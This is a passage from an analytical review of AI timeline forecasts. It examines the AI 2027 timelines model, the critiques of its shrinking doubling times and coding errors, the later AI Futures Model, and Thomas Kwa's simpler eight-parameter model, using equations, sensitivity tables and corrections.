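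Davidson's work is a partial test of Alexander's suggestion. He noted that most measurements had software efficiency doubling every one to two years, but he followed Cotra in choosing a more conservative 2.5 years. He estimated that a more aggressive choice would bring AGI forward by only two to five years. He also varied the parameters one at a time, in what Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* calls a "superficial" sensitivity analysis. The training requirement had the largest effect on the speed of the final transition, followed by the gap between 20% and 100% automation. The current rate of algorithmic progress was not among the seven most important parameters, but the analysis did not rank parameters by their effect on the transition's date.

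Even so, it would have been useful to know about the ten-year swing, because it came from the input Cotra had researched least, which rested mainly on one study of six models. Comparing each input's influence with the evidence behind it would have made algorithmic progress an obvious candidate for more work, even if the requirement ranked higher. Hobbhahn came close to this in 2022. He objected to the fixed rates and, with two more years of data, predicted that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed.

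Working backwards from a date avoids having to choose a range. In the simplified example, a forecaster in 2020 could have calculated that algorithms would need to improve threefold a year for AGI to arrive by 2036, if everything else went as Cotra expected. The fastest rate in the evidence she cited was about 1.9-fold, so the forecaster would probably have thought 2036 unlikely, but would have known to watch the rate of algorithmic improvement.

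## The AI 2027 timelines model and the dispute over its growth curve, 2025

Cotra and Davidson had to estimate how much effective compute their milestones would need. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, avoided that estimate by extrapolating the length of the coding tasks AI could complete. Its forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding at a leading company in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent within the year. Almost a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks.

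In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) each estimated when a company would first have a Superhuman Coder. This AI would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and the company could run 30 copies of it per human research engineer with 5% of its computing power. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed a third set of estimates. The table gives each forecaster's median date, with the 80% interval in brackets.

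| April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon version | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | – |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps version | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All-things-considered forecast | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

### Extending the trend in task length

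METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, times software engineers on programming tasks and then runs each AI on the same tasks several times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original statistical model as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\,\log_2 t$$

where p is the chance that an AI completes a task that takes a human time t. METR fits a and b separately for each AI. The 80% time horizon is the value of t at which p equals 0.8. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting point of the forecast, it was 15 minutes.

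In the time-horizon version, the forecasters counted the doublings between 15 minutes and the level that a Superhuman Coder would need. Jurkovic put that level at about 1.5 months of work, or ten doublings. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work, but he raised the requirement twentyfold to ten years, or 16 doublings. He did this because METR's tasks omit some difficulties of real projects, such as poor feedback, and the people METR timed were neither the very best programmers nor familiar with the code.

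METR had found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. For 2024 onwards it found 3.5 months, but based on only a few models. The forecasters settled on 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, 45% that growth would be superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, and 10% that each doubling would take 10% more.

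The simulation added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models than they have released. It then shortened the total time to account for AI's help with research. The blogger thezvi stresses in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that this help speeds up progress separately from the shrinking doubling times. The simulation applied it in every run, so progress sped up even in the runs with a "constant" doubling time.

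### Doublings that keep getting shorter

Most of the later dispute was about the 10% reduction. If the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one takes a fraction r of the time before it, the time for n doublings is a geometric series:

$$T_n = T_0\left(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1}\right) = T_0\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

If T₀ is 4.5 months and r is 0.9, n doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so even infinitely many doublings take only 45 months.

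| Doublings from 15 minutes | Time horizon reached | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 months of work | 45 months | 29 months |
| 20 | 131 years of work | 90 months | 40 months |
| 30 | 134,000 years of work | 135 months | 43 months |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | Never | 45 months |

A computational physicist, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, rearranged the series to give the time horizon H after t months:

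$$H(t) = H_0\left(1-\frac{(1-r)\,t}{T_0}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln r}$$

The exponent is about −6.6 with these inputs. The bracketed term reaches zero after 45 months, around the end of 2028, and the time horizon becomes infinite. For later dates the formula returns complex numbers. The simulation never reached that point because each run stopped extending the curve once the curve reached the required level.

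The shrinking schedule also makes the date depend much less on the requirement. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, a requirement ten times higher delays the date by 15 months. On the shrinking schedule, raising Lifland's requirement tenfold delays it by only 2.4 months. The next table varies one input at a time for Lifland's 16 doublings, without counting any help from AI with research.

| Input | Range | Constant doubling time | Shrinking doublings |
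|---|---|---|---|
| Required time horizon | 1 month to 1,200 years | 42 to 104 months | 28 to 41 months |
| First doubling time | 2.5 to 9 months | 41 to 147 months | 21 to 74 months |
| Reduction per doubling | 15% to 5% | – | 28 to 51 months |

Shrinking doubling times also weaken Lifland's allowance for what METR's tasks leave out. Raising the required task length from six months to ten years adds 19 months to the forecast if doubling times stay constant, but less than five if they shrink. A forecaster who sets a demanding target to cover suspected missing steps therefore adds very little time.

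The starting level also matters little. A Reddit user reran the simulation with a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, which adds 36 doublings. These would take 13 years at a constant rate, but on the shrinking schedule they delay Lifland's date by about eight months. The most likely arrival date in the rerun was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035 because more than half of the runs did not use the shrinking schedule. So the curve mainly determined the early part of the forecast, the part that made 2027 look plausible.

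The forecasters replied that nobody should change the starting level alone. In their model, the ease of a doubling depends on the AI's ability, not on the date, so a less able AI should also start with a longer doubling time. An AI with a 15-second time horizon would start with a doubling time of 8.4 months and take 39 months to reach 15 minutes. This restores the influence of the starting level but not that of the target.

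### Adding up the remaining gaps

Lifland gave more weight to the benchmarks-and-gaps version because it treated each obstacle separately instead of raising the target to account for them all. It began with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR had tested people for up to eight hours. The median human score after eight hours was 0.66, and the best AI scored about 0.6. The forecasters estimated when AI would reach 1.5, roughly the level of the best human, and then how many months it would take to close each remaining gap at the 2024 pace of progress.

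| Median months for each gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Larger codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum of the medians** | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

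Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so the gaps between them occur in sequence and their durations add. The forecasters gave the gaps a correlation of 0.7, reasoning that if one ability proves hard to achieve, the others probably will too. Drawing each gap independently would have let long and short gaps partly cancel out, making the total look too certain. For six equally uncertain gaps, the correlation roughly doubles the spread of the total compared with independent draws.

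Lifland and Jurkovic differed by a factor of about 80 on the time horizon that the first version required, yet in this version both chose a median of about half a month, which titotal and thezvi both found odd. The estimates are consistent because Lifland's ten years in the first version included an allowance for obstacles that are counted separately in this one.

The last gap was an explicit allowance for steps that nobody had named, for which Lifland gave an interval of 1 to 30 months. Because the distribution has a long upper tail, the average delay was about 13 months, more than twice the median. Few timeline models include such an allowance, but Lifland and Jurkovic did not explain how they chose their figures. The allowance also covers only missing stages that eventually end. It cannot represent a necessary idea that might never be found, or an unknown feedback effect that would bring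 the date forward.

*Comments on AI 2027* also objects that people tend to discover new gaps once AI has crossed the ones they listed. It includes a reply that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the goal, along with the concession that people once thought playing chess well would require general intelligence. If new gaps do keep appearing, an allowance of about an eighth of Lifland's total is probably too small. Counting the unexpected obstacles that followed earlier benchmarks would have given the allowance some basis.

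### FutureSearch's longer estimates

FutureSearch used the same structure as Lifland and the same estimate for when AI would saturate RE-Bench, but its model median was January 2032. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch explains the difference gap by gap.

The forecasters disagreed most about work without ready feedback. Developers train AI on human ratings or on automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. Schwarz thought that if a project takes a person six months, researchers might need about as long to produce training examples or verify the AI's attempts. FutureSearch also doubted that progress on small programs would carry over to 20,000-line changes in very large ones. It expected the price of running AI to fall about tenfold a year, while Lifland and Jurkovic used a measured trend of about fiftyfold. Its main guess at an unforeseen obstacle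 was coordination among many AI agents, which would have to agree on an approach, divide the work and fit the results together.

FutureSearch's all-things-considered median was later still, at November 2033. FutureSearch's *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025) adds that experiments can take months, that companies may prioritize consumer revenue over automating their own research, and that governments would have more time to intervene if progress were slower.

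These estimates are also judgements, and they don't show that Lifland's were wrong. But the model's structure did not by itself imply a date near 2027, since FutureSearch's total was more than twice Jurkovic's for the same list of gaps.

The other forecasters then moved towards FutureSearch's forecast. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) reports that by October 2025 the median of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had moved from 2028 to 2029, and Lifland's was about 2032. FutureSearch counted this as light evidence for its view. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that the shift reversed in April 2026, when Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts about 1.5 years earlier. It also reports that Schwarz moved from 2032 to 2031.

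### Are later doublings really easier?

titotal's critique, published in June 2025, argued that the shrinking schedule had almost no support. One of the forecasters' reasons was the fall in METR's doubling time from seven months to 3.5. titotal replied that this could equally be a new constant rate, or a one-time gain from training AI to carry out tasks on its own. The forecasters later agreed that it was weak evidence.

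In their reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so moving from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's 50% time horizon was 4 minutes, within this range, so some of the fast growth after GPT-4 may reflect METR's choice of tasks. Outside this range, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of task length, with no clear sign that later doublings get easier. But METR's tasks are too short to test horizons of months and years, where the forecasters most expected doublings to get easier.

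The forecasters had also argued from the fact that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this supported the opposite conclusion, because it makes progress look faster than it is. If an older model sat unreleased for seven months and a newer one for one month, the gap between finishing the two was six months longer than the release dates suggest. The forecasters withdrew the argument.

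They relied more on a claim about skills. Lifland thought that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks should be easier than going from one day to two, because long projects depend on planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes, and an AI uses these skills repeatedly at every scale. Short tasks depend more on separate pieces of specialised knowledge, so progress on one helps less with the next. titotal doubted that this applied to AI that learns from examples, because there are far more tutorials for short tasks than for year-long ones. thezvi sided with Lifland, arguing that anyone who can work reliably for a year has already solved most of what makes working for ten years difficult.

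The argument is plausible for long tasks, but the original model applied the reduction to tasks as short as 15 minutes. Lifland later said he expected a substantial effect only for tasks of weeks to months, and that the curve was too aggressive at shorter lengths. If doubling times start to shrink only at one-week tasks, Lifland's 16 doublings take 60 months, compared with 37 if they shrink from the start and 73 if they never do. His May 2025 revision made an early start less likely, which pushed the median of the time-horizon version back by five months. titotal found the delayed start arbitrary, though it fits the argument about skills better than an immediate one.

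By the end of 2025 the forecasters were defending superexponential growth mainly by arguing that an AI's time horizon could become infinite, an argument they had earlier mentioned without fully endorsing. METR defines a task's length by how long it takes people. If an AI were better than people at coding tasks of every length, its success rate might never fall below 80%, however long the task, and its time horizon would then be infinite. If a finite amount of effective compute is enough to produce such an AI, a constant doubling rate can't describe the whole path, because it gives only a finite time horizon for any finite amount of compute.

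This reasoning is valid, but it doesn't establish when growth must speed up. Growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before that AI appears. The time horizon could also stay finite, because METR measures whether an AI succeeds, not whether it beats a person, and even a superhuman AI might fail more often on longer tasks. The forecasters nonetheless concluded that they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. The argument justifies a high probability that growth speeds up eventually, but not the 10% reduction or when it starts.

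### Missing uncertainty and mismatched code

titotal also objected that the simulation used a single value for the current time horizon and for the 10% reduction. The first omission hardly matters. On the shrinking schedule, a twofold error in the starting level moves Lifland's date by less than a month. The second is serious, because changing the reduction from 5% to 15% moves the date by almost two years. Lifland gave it a distribution in May 2025. The median moved by only a month, since higher and lower values largely offset each other, but an input can leave the median alone and still change the early and late ends of the forecast.

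The report fitted an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores and obtained a saturation date in 2026, but this step was not in the simulation code, which used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. Jurkovic's 80% interval for saturation ended in November 2026 and Lifland's in January 2031. titotal at first wrote that the report had left these intervals out, then found them in a table and apologised. Lifland said the fitted curve had informed the estimates and agreed to make this clearer.

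The fit depended on a guess that scores would level off at about 2.0. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the curve showed that scores had already nearly stopped rising. Lifland rejected that result because METR's reference solutions score 1.0, well above the estimated ceiling. This is a good reason to reject the estimate, but it confirms that the scores alone could not determine the date.

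A graph on the *AI 2027* website caused more trouble because its curve did not come from the model. The curve made each doubling 15% easier, not 10%. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, had cited new AI results as fitting the curve. The forecasters apologised and later found a separate coding error in it.

### Other curves through the same points

titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable values. They matched the data about equally well. One was the shrinking schedule, with a first doubling of 4.6 months and a reduction of 8.4%, and it reached an infinite time horizon by 2030. The other sped up more gently and reached a few months. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend, without endorsing any of them.

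| Curve | Reaches Jurkovic's requirement | Reaches Lifland's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*, shrinking doublings plus AI's help with research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Constant growth at the 2024–2025 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-term trend | 2031 | 2035 |
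| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

The two requirements give dates four years apart on METR's trend and the same date on the fastest curve.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) makes a fuller case that growth is levelling off. It fits an S-shaped curve to METR's data and suggests that gains from larger models had already flattened, while adding step-by-step reasoning kept overall progress going for a time. METR had tried an S-shaped curve too and found that growth would not start to slow until far in the future. The later data do not favour a plateau, as METR's chart still showed exponential growth when its last point, Claude Mythos, appeared in May 2026.

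thezvi accepted that many curves fit but thought titotal had set the wrong test, because the forecasters were also using what they knew about how AI develops. That defence works for choosing among curves. It doesn't justify treating the reduction as exactly 10%, and thezvi agreed that the model understated its uncertainty.

### What the corrections changed

The most serious mistake titotal found was in the formula for how much AI speeds up research. Lifland estimated that in early 2025 algorithmic progress was about 1.1 times as fast as it would be without AI, and that a Superhuman Coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. For the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean of these two numbers, 3.06. titotal extended the formula back to 2022 and got a factor of about 0.6, which would mean that AI tools were slowing researchers down that year.

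Lifland had meant to interpolate only the gain above 1, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a factor of 1.87 at the halfway point. The model assumed that half of all progress came from growth in computation, which AI did not speed up. Under that assumption, 60 months of progress at the 2024 pace takes an estimated 31 months with the faulty formula and 39 with the intended one. In the full simulation, the correction moved the median forecast about nine months later.

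Another outside critic, Peter Johnson, had already prompted the May 2025 revision, which moved the median of the time-horizon version from August 2027 to February 2029. Most of that change came from a better treatment of diminishing returns. The revised model followed Davidson in assuming that each doubling of total research effort yields the same amount of progress. With titotal's correction as well, the median became November 2029, and the chance of a Superhuman Coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

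Most of this 27-month shift came from changing how the model turned research effort into progress, not from better measurements of its inputs. Varying the inputs over their ranges would not have revealed either problem, but running the model backwards revealed the faulty formula. The forecasters admitted that they would have caught it if they had tried this before publication. With the formula fixed, the shrinking schedule also matched past time horizons much better, which they credited largely to luck.

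### A flawed model or unaided judgement

titotal had no objection to rough models as an exercise, but did object to people making life decisions on the strength of one. A physicist would want either a strong theoretical reason for a model or a record of matching data, and titotal thought this one had neither. The many charts and the published code could also make guesses look like measurements. titotal recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty.

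The forecasters replied that everyone has to act on some view of the future. Someone deciding whether to start law school is assuming something about AI, even if they never state a probability. They argued that the alternative to a model is intuition alone, which is worse than intuition combined with a model. They accepted that they could have been clearer about how much of the forecast was judgement, and in December 2025 they added a notice saying so. Lifland also acknowledged that his existing beliefs had probably influenced his choice of inputs.

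The episode gives some support to the forecasters' side. titotal and Johnson could find the errors because the code was public, and the AI Futures Project paid each of them $500 for doing so. They could not have checked an intuitive forecast by running it backwards to 2022. Before publication, Kokotajlo also moved his own median later, to 2028, partly because of the model.

Lifland's judgement also did well, however. His all-things-considered median in April 2025 was 2030, two to three years later than his models' medians, because he expected the factors they left out to cause delay on balance. The corrected version of the time-horizon model gave almost the same date, although for different reasons.

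Events have since followed the scenario more closely than the corrections might suggest. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters estimated that the world was moving about 70% to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. If that ratio held, the Superhuman Coder that the scenario places in March 2027 would arrive between about May 2027 and January 2028. The forecasters were assessing their own scenario, and their estimate doesn't show that the faulty formula was right. But fixing a model's known errors does not guarantee a more accurate date, because other errors may have been offsetting them.

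## The AI Futures Model and a simpler rival, December 2025–February 2026

The corrections of 2025 did not change the design of the AI 2027 timelines model, but in December the forecasters replaced it. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses one set of equations, with 33 parameters, for the whole path from today's coding assistants to superintelligence. Measurements support some of the parameter values, and the forecasters say the rest are intuitive guesses. With Lifland's values, the median date for full automation of coding is late 2030.

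### From coding to superintelligence

The same equations apply in all three stages, but the main source of progress changes. AI takes over coding in the first stage and research judgement in the second. In the third, it improves itself after people have stopped contributing.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Replace a leading company's whole coding staff, using 5% of its computing power |
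| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Also match the company's best researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Beat that researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Beat the best humans at those tasks by twice the gap between the best and the median professional |

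The quantity behind all of these is effective compute. Training computation follows a schedule that the forecasters set, and software efficiency S grows according to

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S^{1-\beta} \times \text{taste} \times X$$

Research taste is skill at setting directions, picking experiments and learning from them. X is the rate at which the company completes experiments. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find. After S doubles, the same percentage growth needs 2^β times as much research effort, or 1.24 times at Lifland's median of 0.315.

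Experiments need both programmers and computing power, so X combines the two:

$$X = \left(a K^{\rho} + (1-a) N^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

K is computing power for experiments and N is coding work, both adjusted for diminishing returns, and the parameter *a* sets their relative weight. Because ρ is negative (about −0.15), even unlimited coding work would speed up research only by a fixed factor. The forecasters' 90% interval for that factor is 2 to 201.

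To estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, the model extends METR's time-horizon trend, as its predecessor did, but plots it against effective compute instead of calendar time. Time horizons therefore grow more slowly if developers run short of chips or money, and faster if AI helps with research. Lifland's median estimate is that an Automated Coder requires a horizon of about 125 years. Before that point, the model uses an S-shaped curve for the share of coding that AI can do. The curve starts from an estimate that AI in late 2025 was as useful as having 1.8 times as many programmers. Because adding programmers brings diminishing returns, the model takes roughly the square root of 1.8, which makes coding about 1.3 times as fast.

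In the second stage, the model gives the median researcher a taste of 1 and the best in a thousand a taste of 3.7, so each standard deviation multiplies the value of an experiment by about 1.5. AI gains a fixed number of standard deviations for each order of magnitude of effective compute. Twelve people who answered a survey for the forecasters gave estimates that roughly fit this pattern within the human range. At nine standard deviations above the median, the same rule gives experiments about 45 times as valuable, and no human example can confirm that. (The model does include an upper limit on taste.)

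The third stage depends on whether better taste alone can keep research accelerating. If taste grows as the power m of effective compute, each doubling of research speed takes b times as long as the one before, where

$$b = 2^{\beta/m - 1}$$

When m is larger than β, b is below 1 and the doublings get quicker. The forecasters call this a taste-only singularity. At Lifland's medians m is 0.248, so b is 1.2 and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. But b is below 1 in 38% of his simulations and below 0.7, roughly its value in the AI 2027 forecast, in 17%. Computing power also keeps growing, so progress can be rapid without a singularity. Superintelligence follows the Automated Coder within a year in 26% of Lifland's simulations and within three years in 43%. Kokotajlo trusts this part of the model less than its dates for automated coding.

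The forecasters had inferred how fast taste improves from how quickly AI passed through the human range at other skills. *TasteVal* (2026) measured it more directly, on eight AI research problems. Twenty AI models and 24 human experts each had 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor, and a separate AI wrote the code so that scores would reflect the choice of experiments. Since December 2025, the models' efficiency with that computing power had doubled with every 4.6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of general ability. Kokotajlo's settings of August 2026 implied a doubling about every 8 points. Substituting the measured rate raised the chance of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

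The 95% interval for the measured rate runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points, which includes Kokotajlo's figure. *TasteVal* also scored the quality of each model's final result, and that measure showed no speed-up in December 2025. *TasteVal* did not test the choice of which problems to work on. The date for superintelligence depends heavily on m, which is still uncertain.

A taste-only singularity also depends on the form of the equation. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) compares two equations for the growth of an ability A. If A grows at a rate proportional to A^r, with r above 1, it becomes infinite at a finite date. If the rate is proportional to A log A, A eventually outpaces every exponential but stays finite at every date. Ord shows that A can become infinite in finite time only if the time each round of improvement takes shrinks toward zero. A minimum time for training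 a new model would rule that out. The December model had no such delay, but the forecasters added one in August 2026, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

### Where the five years came from

To compare the two models, the forecasters set every parameter to Lifland's median and calculated a date for the Superhuman Coder, the milestone used in the April 2025 forecast. The old model with shrinking doubling times gave January 2027, and the new one gave December 2031.

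| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Updated parameter values, mostly for time horizons | About 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the Superhuman Coder | About 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments added as an input to research | About 1 year |

Two flaws in the old model account for the second row. First, permanently doubling research effort permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency, as if ideas never became harder to find. In the new equation, the same doubling raises the growth rate only temporarily. With β at 0.315 and everything else unchanged, software eventually becomes about nine times as efficient as it would have been, but its efficiency grows no faster. Second, the old model overestimated the contribution of AI that was only part of the way to the Superhuman Coder. About half of that overestimate came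 from the interpolation bug, and the rest from an optimistic choice of curve.

These are largely the flaws that outside critics identified earlier in 2025, when corrections pushed the old model's median back by 27 months. Much of the five-year shift therefore predated December.

New measurements explain little of the five-year change. Slower-than-expected growth in the 80% time horizon added 0.6 years, and even that figure excludes a strong result by Claude Opus 4.5 at the 50% level. At least three years came from the model's structure, namely its treatment of early automation and the missing input of computing power for experiments. Another year came from a revised projection that computing power and staff will grow more slowly. AI Futures Project says improvements in modelling changed its views more than the new evidence did.

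The split is approximate, because when quantities multiply, the share credited to each change depends on the order of the changes. For example, if a forecaster raises a gap from 10 to 12 orders of magnitude and halves growth from 1.0 order a year to 0.5, the wait rises from 10 years to 24. The change in growth accounts for 10 of the 14 extra years if it is made first and 12 if it is made second. The difference between the old and new forecasts also depends on the baseline. With a constant doubling time, the old model gave September 2028, which shrinks the difference to three and a quarter years.

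Evidence had more influence over a longer period. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) records that Lifland's median forecast for AGI was 2060 when he made it in 2021, and had moved up to 2031 by April 2025. He attributes a good part of that change to AI progressing faster than he had expected. By November 2025 his median had moved later again, to 2035, mostly because of corrections to the old model and early results from the new one.

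Several newspapers reported a larger change than the forecasters had made. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. The newspapers compared 2027, which had been the most likely single year in April 2025, with a new date from a model run with every parameter set to its median. When a forecast has a long late tail, the most likely year comes well before the median. The date from such a run can also differ from the median of the simulations. For example, if two stages are each equally likely to take 6, 12 or 24 months, their medians add up to 24 months, but the median of the total is 30.

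### The parameter that moves the date by 21 years

The new model still needs an assumption about whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. Its "doubling difficulty growth factor" is the number of orders of magnitude of effective compute that each doubling requires, divided by the number the previous doubling required. A factor of 1 makes growth exponential in effective compute, and a lower factor makes it superexponential. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR reported in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* that this factor alone could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

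An invented example shows how one number can do this. Suppose the next doubling takes 0.55 orders of magnitude of effective compute, and 20 doublings remain, enough to extend a horizon from 15 minutes to 131 years. Effective compute grows by 1.65 orders of magnitude a year for four years. After that, chips and staff become harder to add, and growth falls to 0.5 orders a year.

| Difficulty factor | Orders of magnitude needed | Wait if growth never slows | Wait with the slowdown |
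|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3.5 | 2.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 0.90 | 4.8 | 2.9 years | 2.9 years |
| 0.95 | 7.1 | 4.3 years | 4.9 years |
| 1.00 | 11.0 | 6.7 years | 12.8 years |

Raising the factor from 0.90 to 1.00 slightly more than doubles the effective compute needed, but it more than quadruples the wait, because most of the extra growth has to happen in the years when growth is slow. The factor's effect on the wait therefore depends on the projections for chips and staff and on the required time horizon.

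Kokotajlo tried purely exponential growth while keeping his own values for everything else. His forecast for the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034, a much smaller delay than in Kwa's example. A user of the model's public website who made the same change got 2042, presumably because other settings differed. Kokotajlo then used a doubling time of about four months, the rate measured since companies began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. This faster rate brought the forecast back to 2030, removing four of the five years that the switch to exponential growth had added.

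He doubted that the four-month rate would last. Other benchmarks had sped up at about the same time, though nobody had a theory that their growth should be superexponential. A simpler explanation was that companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which they could not keep doing at that pace once it took up most of their training computation. He was also unsure about holding the other settings fixed, because switching to exponential growth changed how he interpreted time horizons and might also change the requirement for the Automated Coder.

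### Kwa's eight parameters

Kwa thought that time horizons were too poorly defined to settle the difficulty factor, and built a model without them in about 15 hours. It has eight parameters and two equations:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{1-\beta}$$

$$f = \sigma\big(v\,(\log(CS) - \log E_{hac})\big)$$

S is again software efficiency. L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. As in Davidson's model, each remaining task gets 1/(1 − f) times as much human labour. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and computing power. In the second equation, σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. E_hac is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is the speed of automation. The share rises from 50% to 73% when effective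 compute grows from E_hac by a factor of e^(1/v).

| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5 times a year |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Labour's share of the returns, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Total returns, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty of finding improvements, β | 0.3 to 1 |
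| Human researchers | Double yearly until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
| Computing power | Grows 2.6 times a year until 2029, then more slowly |

Kwa calls these values educated guesses, taken from other timeline models and from asking around. Each uncertain input has a triangular distribution, in which probability rises in a straight line from the low end of the range to a peak, then falls the same way to the high end. Kwa samples each input independently of the others.

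The median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032. In most simulations, software is at least a thousand times as efficient by 2035 as at the start, and research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high.

The distance-over-speed formula gives close to the same date. At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, AI does 37.5% of tasks in January 2026 and 1/v is 2.85, so reaching 99% takes another 6.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute. With software growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, effective compute grows by 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, and AI reaches 99% after 5.7 years, in late 2031. If 1/v is 1.5, the date is early 2029, and if it is 4.2, the date is 2034. The full model's median is somewhat later, which fits its assumption that staff and computing power grow more slowly from 2029.

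In this model, automation speeds up research less than growth in computing power does. When 99% of tasks are automated, people can put 100 times as much labour into each remaining task, but with α at about 0.2, that makes research only 2.5 times as fast.

Kwa's sensitivity analysis fixed one input at a time, drew the others at random and recorded the median date. Slow automation and a high β caused the longest delays. The median reached 2036 only when 1/v passed 3.6, at which point raising automation from 50% to 73% takes a 37-fold gain in effective compute. With β at 0.9, the median was 2034. Labour's share of the returns had little effect on the date, because automation was multiplying labour while computing power was also growing fast.

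### How much the agreement is worth

Kwa concluded that the AI Futures Model's findings are "fairly robust to simplifications". He expected any reasonable model to put the arrival of superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it.

Three of Kwa's simplifications should delay the date: growth never becomes superexponential, AI never does 100% of the work, and AI labour on one task cannot make up for a shortage on another. His model also starts from different evidence, using the growth of software efficiency where the larger model uses time horizons. A date near 2030 therefore does not require superexponential time horizons or a separate treatment of research taste. This finding is especially useful for assessing the difficulty factor.

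One of Kwa's choices has the opposite effect. His first equation multiplies labour and computing power, so unlimited computing power would allow unlimited progress even with a fixed staff. Lifland had rejected that form as implausible. Kwa replied that the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold over the years in question, too little to matter much. That holds in his model, but the ratio can change far more in the larger model, where AI eventually does all the coding.

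The agreement is still weaker evidence than it would be if the two forecasts were independent. Both models measure ability in effective compute, use the same equation for diminishing returns and make automation follow an S-shaped curve. Kwa also set the growth of computing power after 2030 to approximate the larger model's. If that growth is too high, both dates are too early. The milestones also differ, because the Automated Coder covers only coding, while Kwa's 99% covers all AI research.

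The two models differ much more in their range of dates than in their median. With Lifland's values, the AI Futures Model gives a 10% chance that the Automated Coder arrives after 2062. One of its developers told Kwa that the simple model's probability of reaching 99% automation before 2040 seemed implausibly high. Kwa agreed that he was much less certain than the simple model's output implied.

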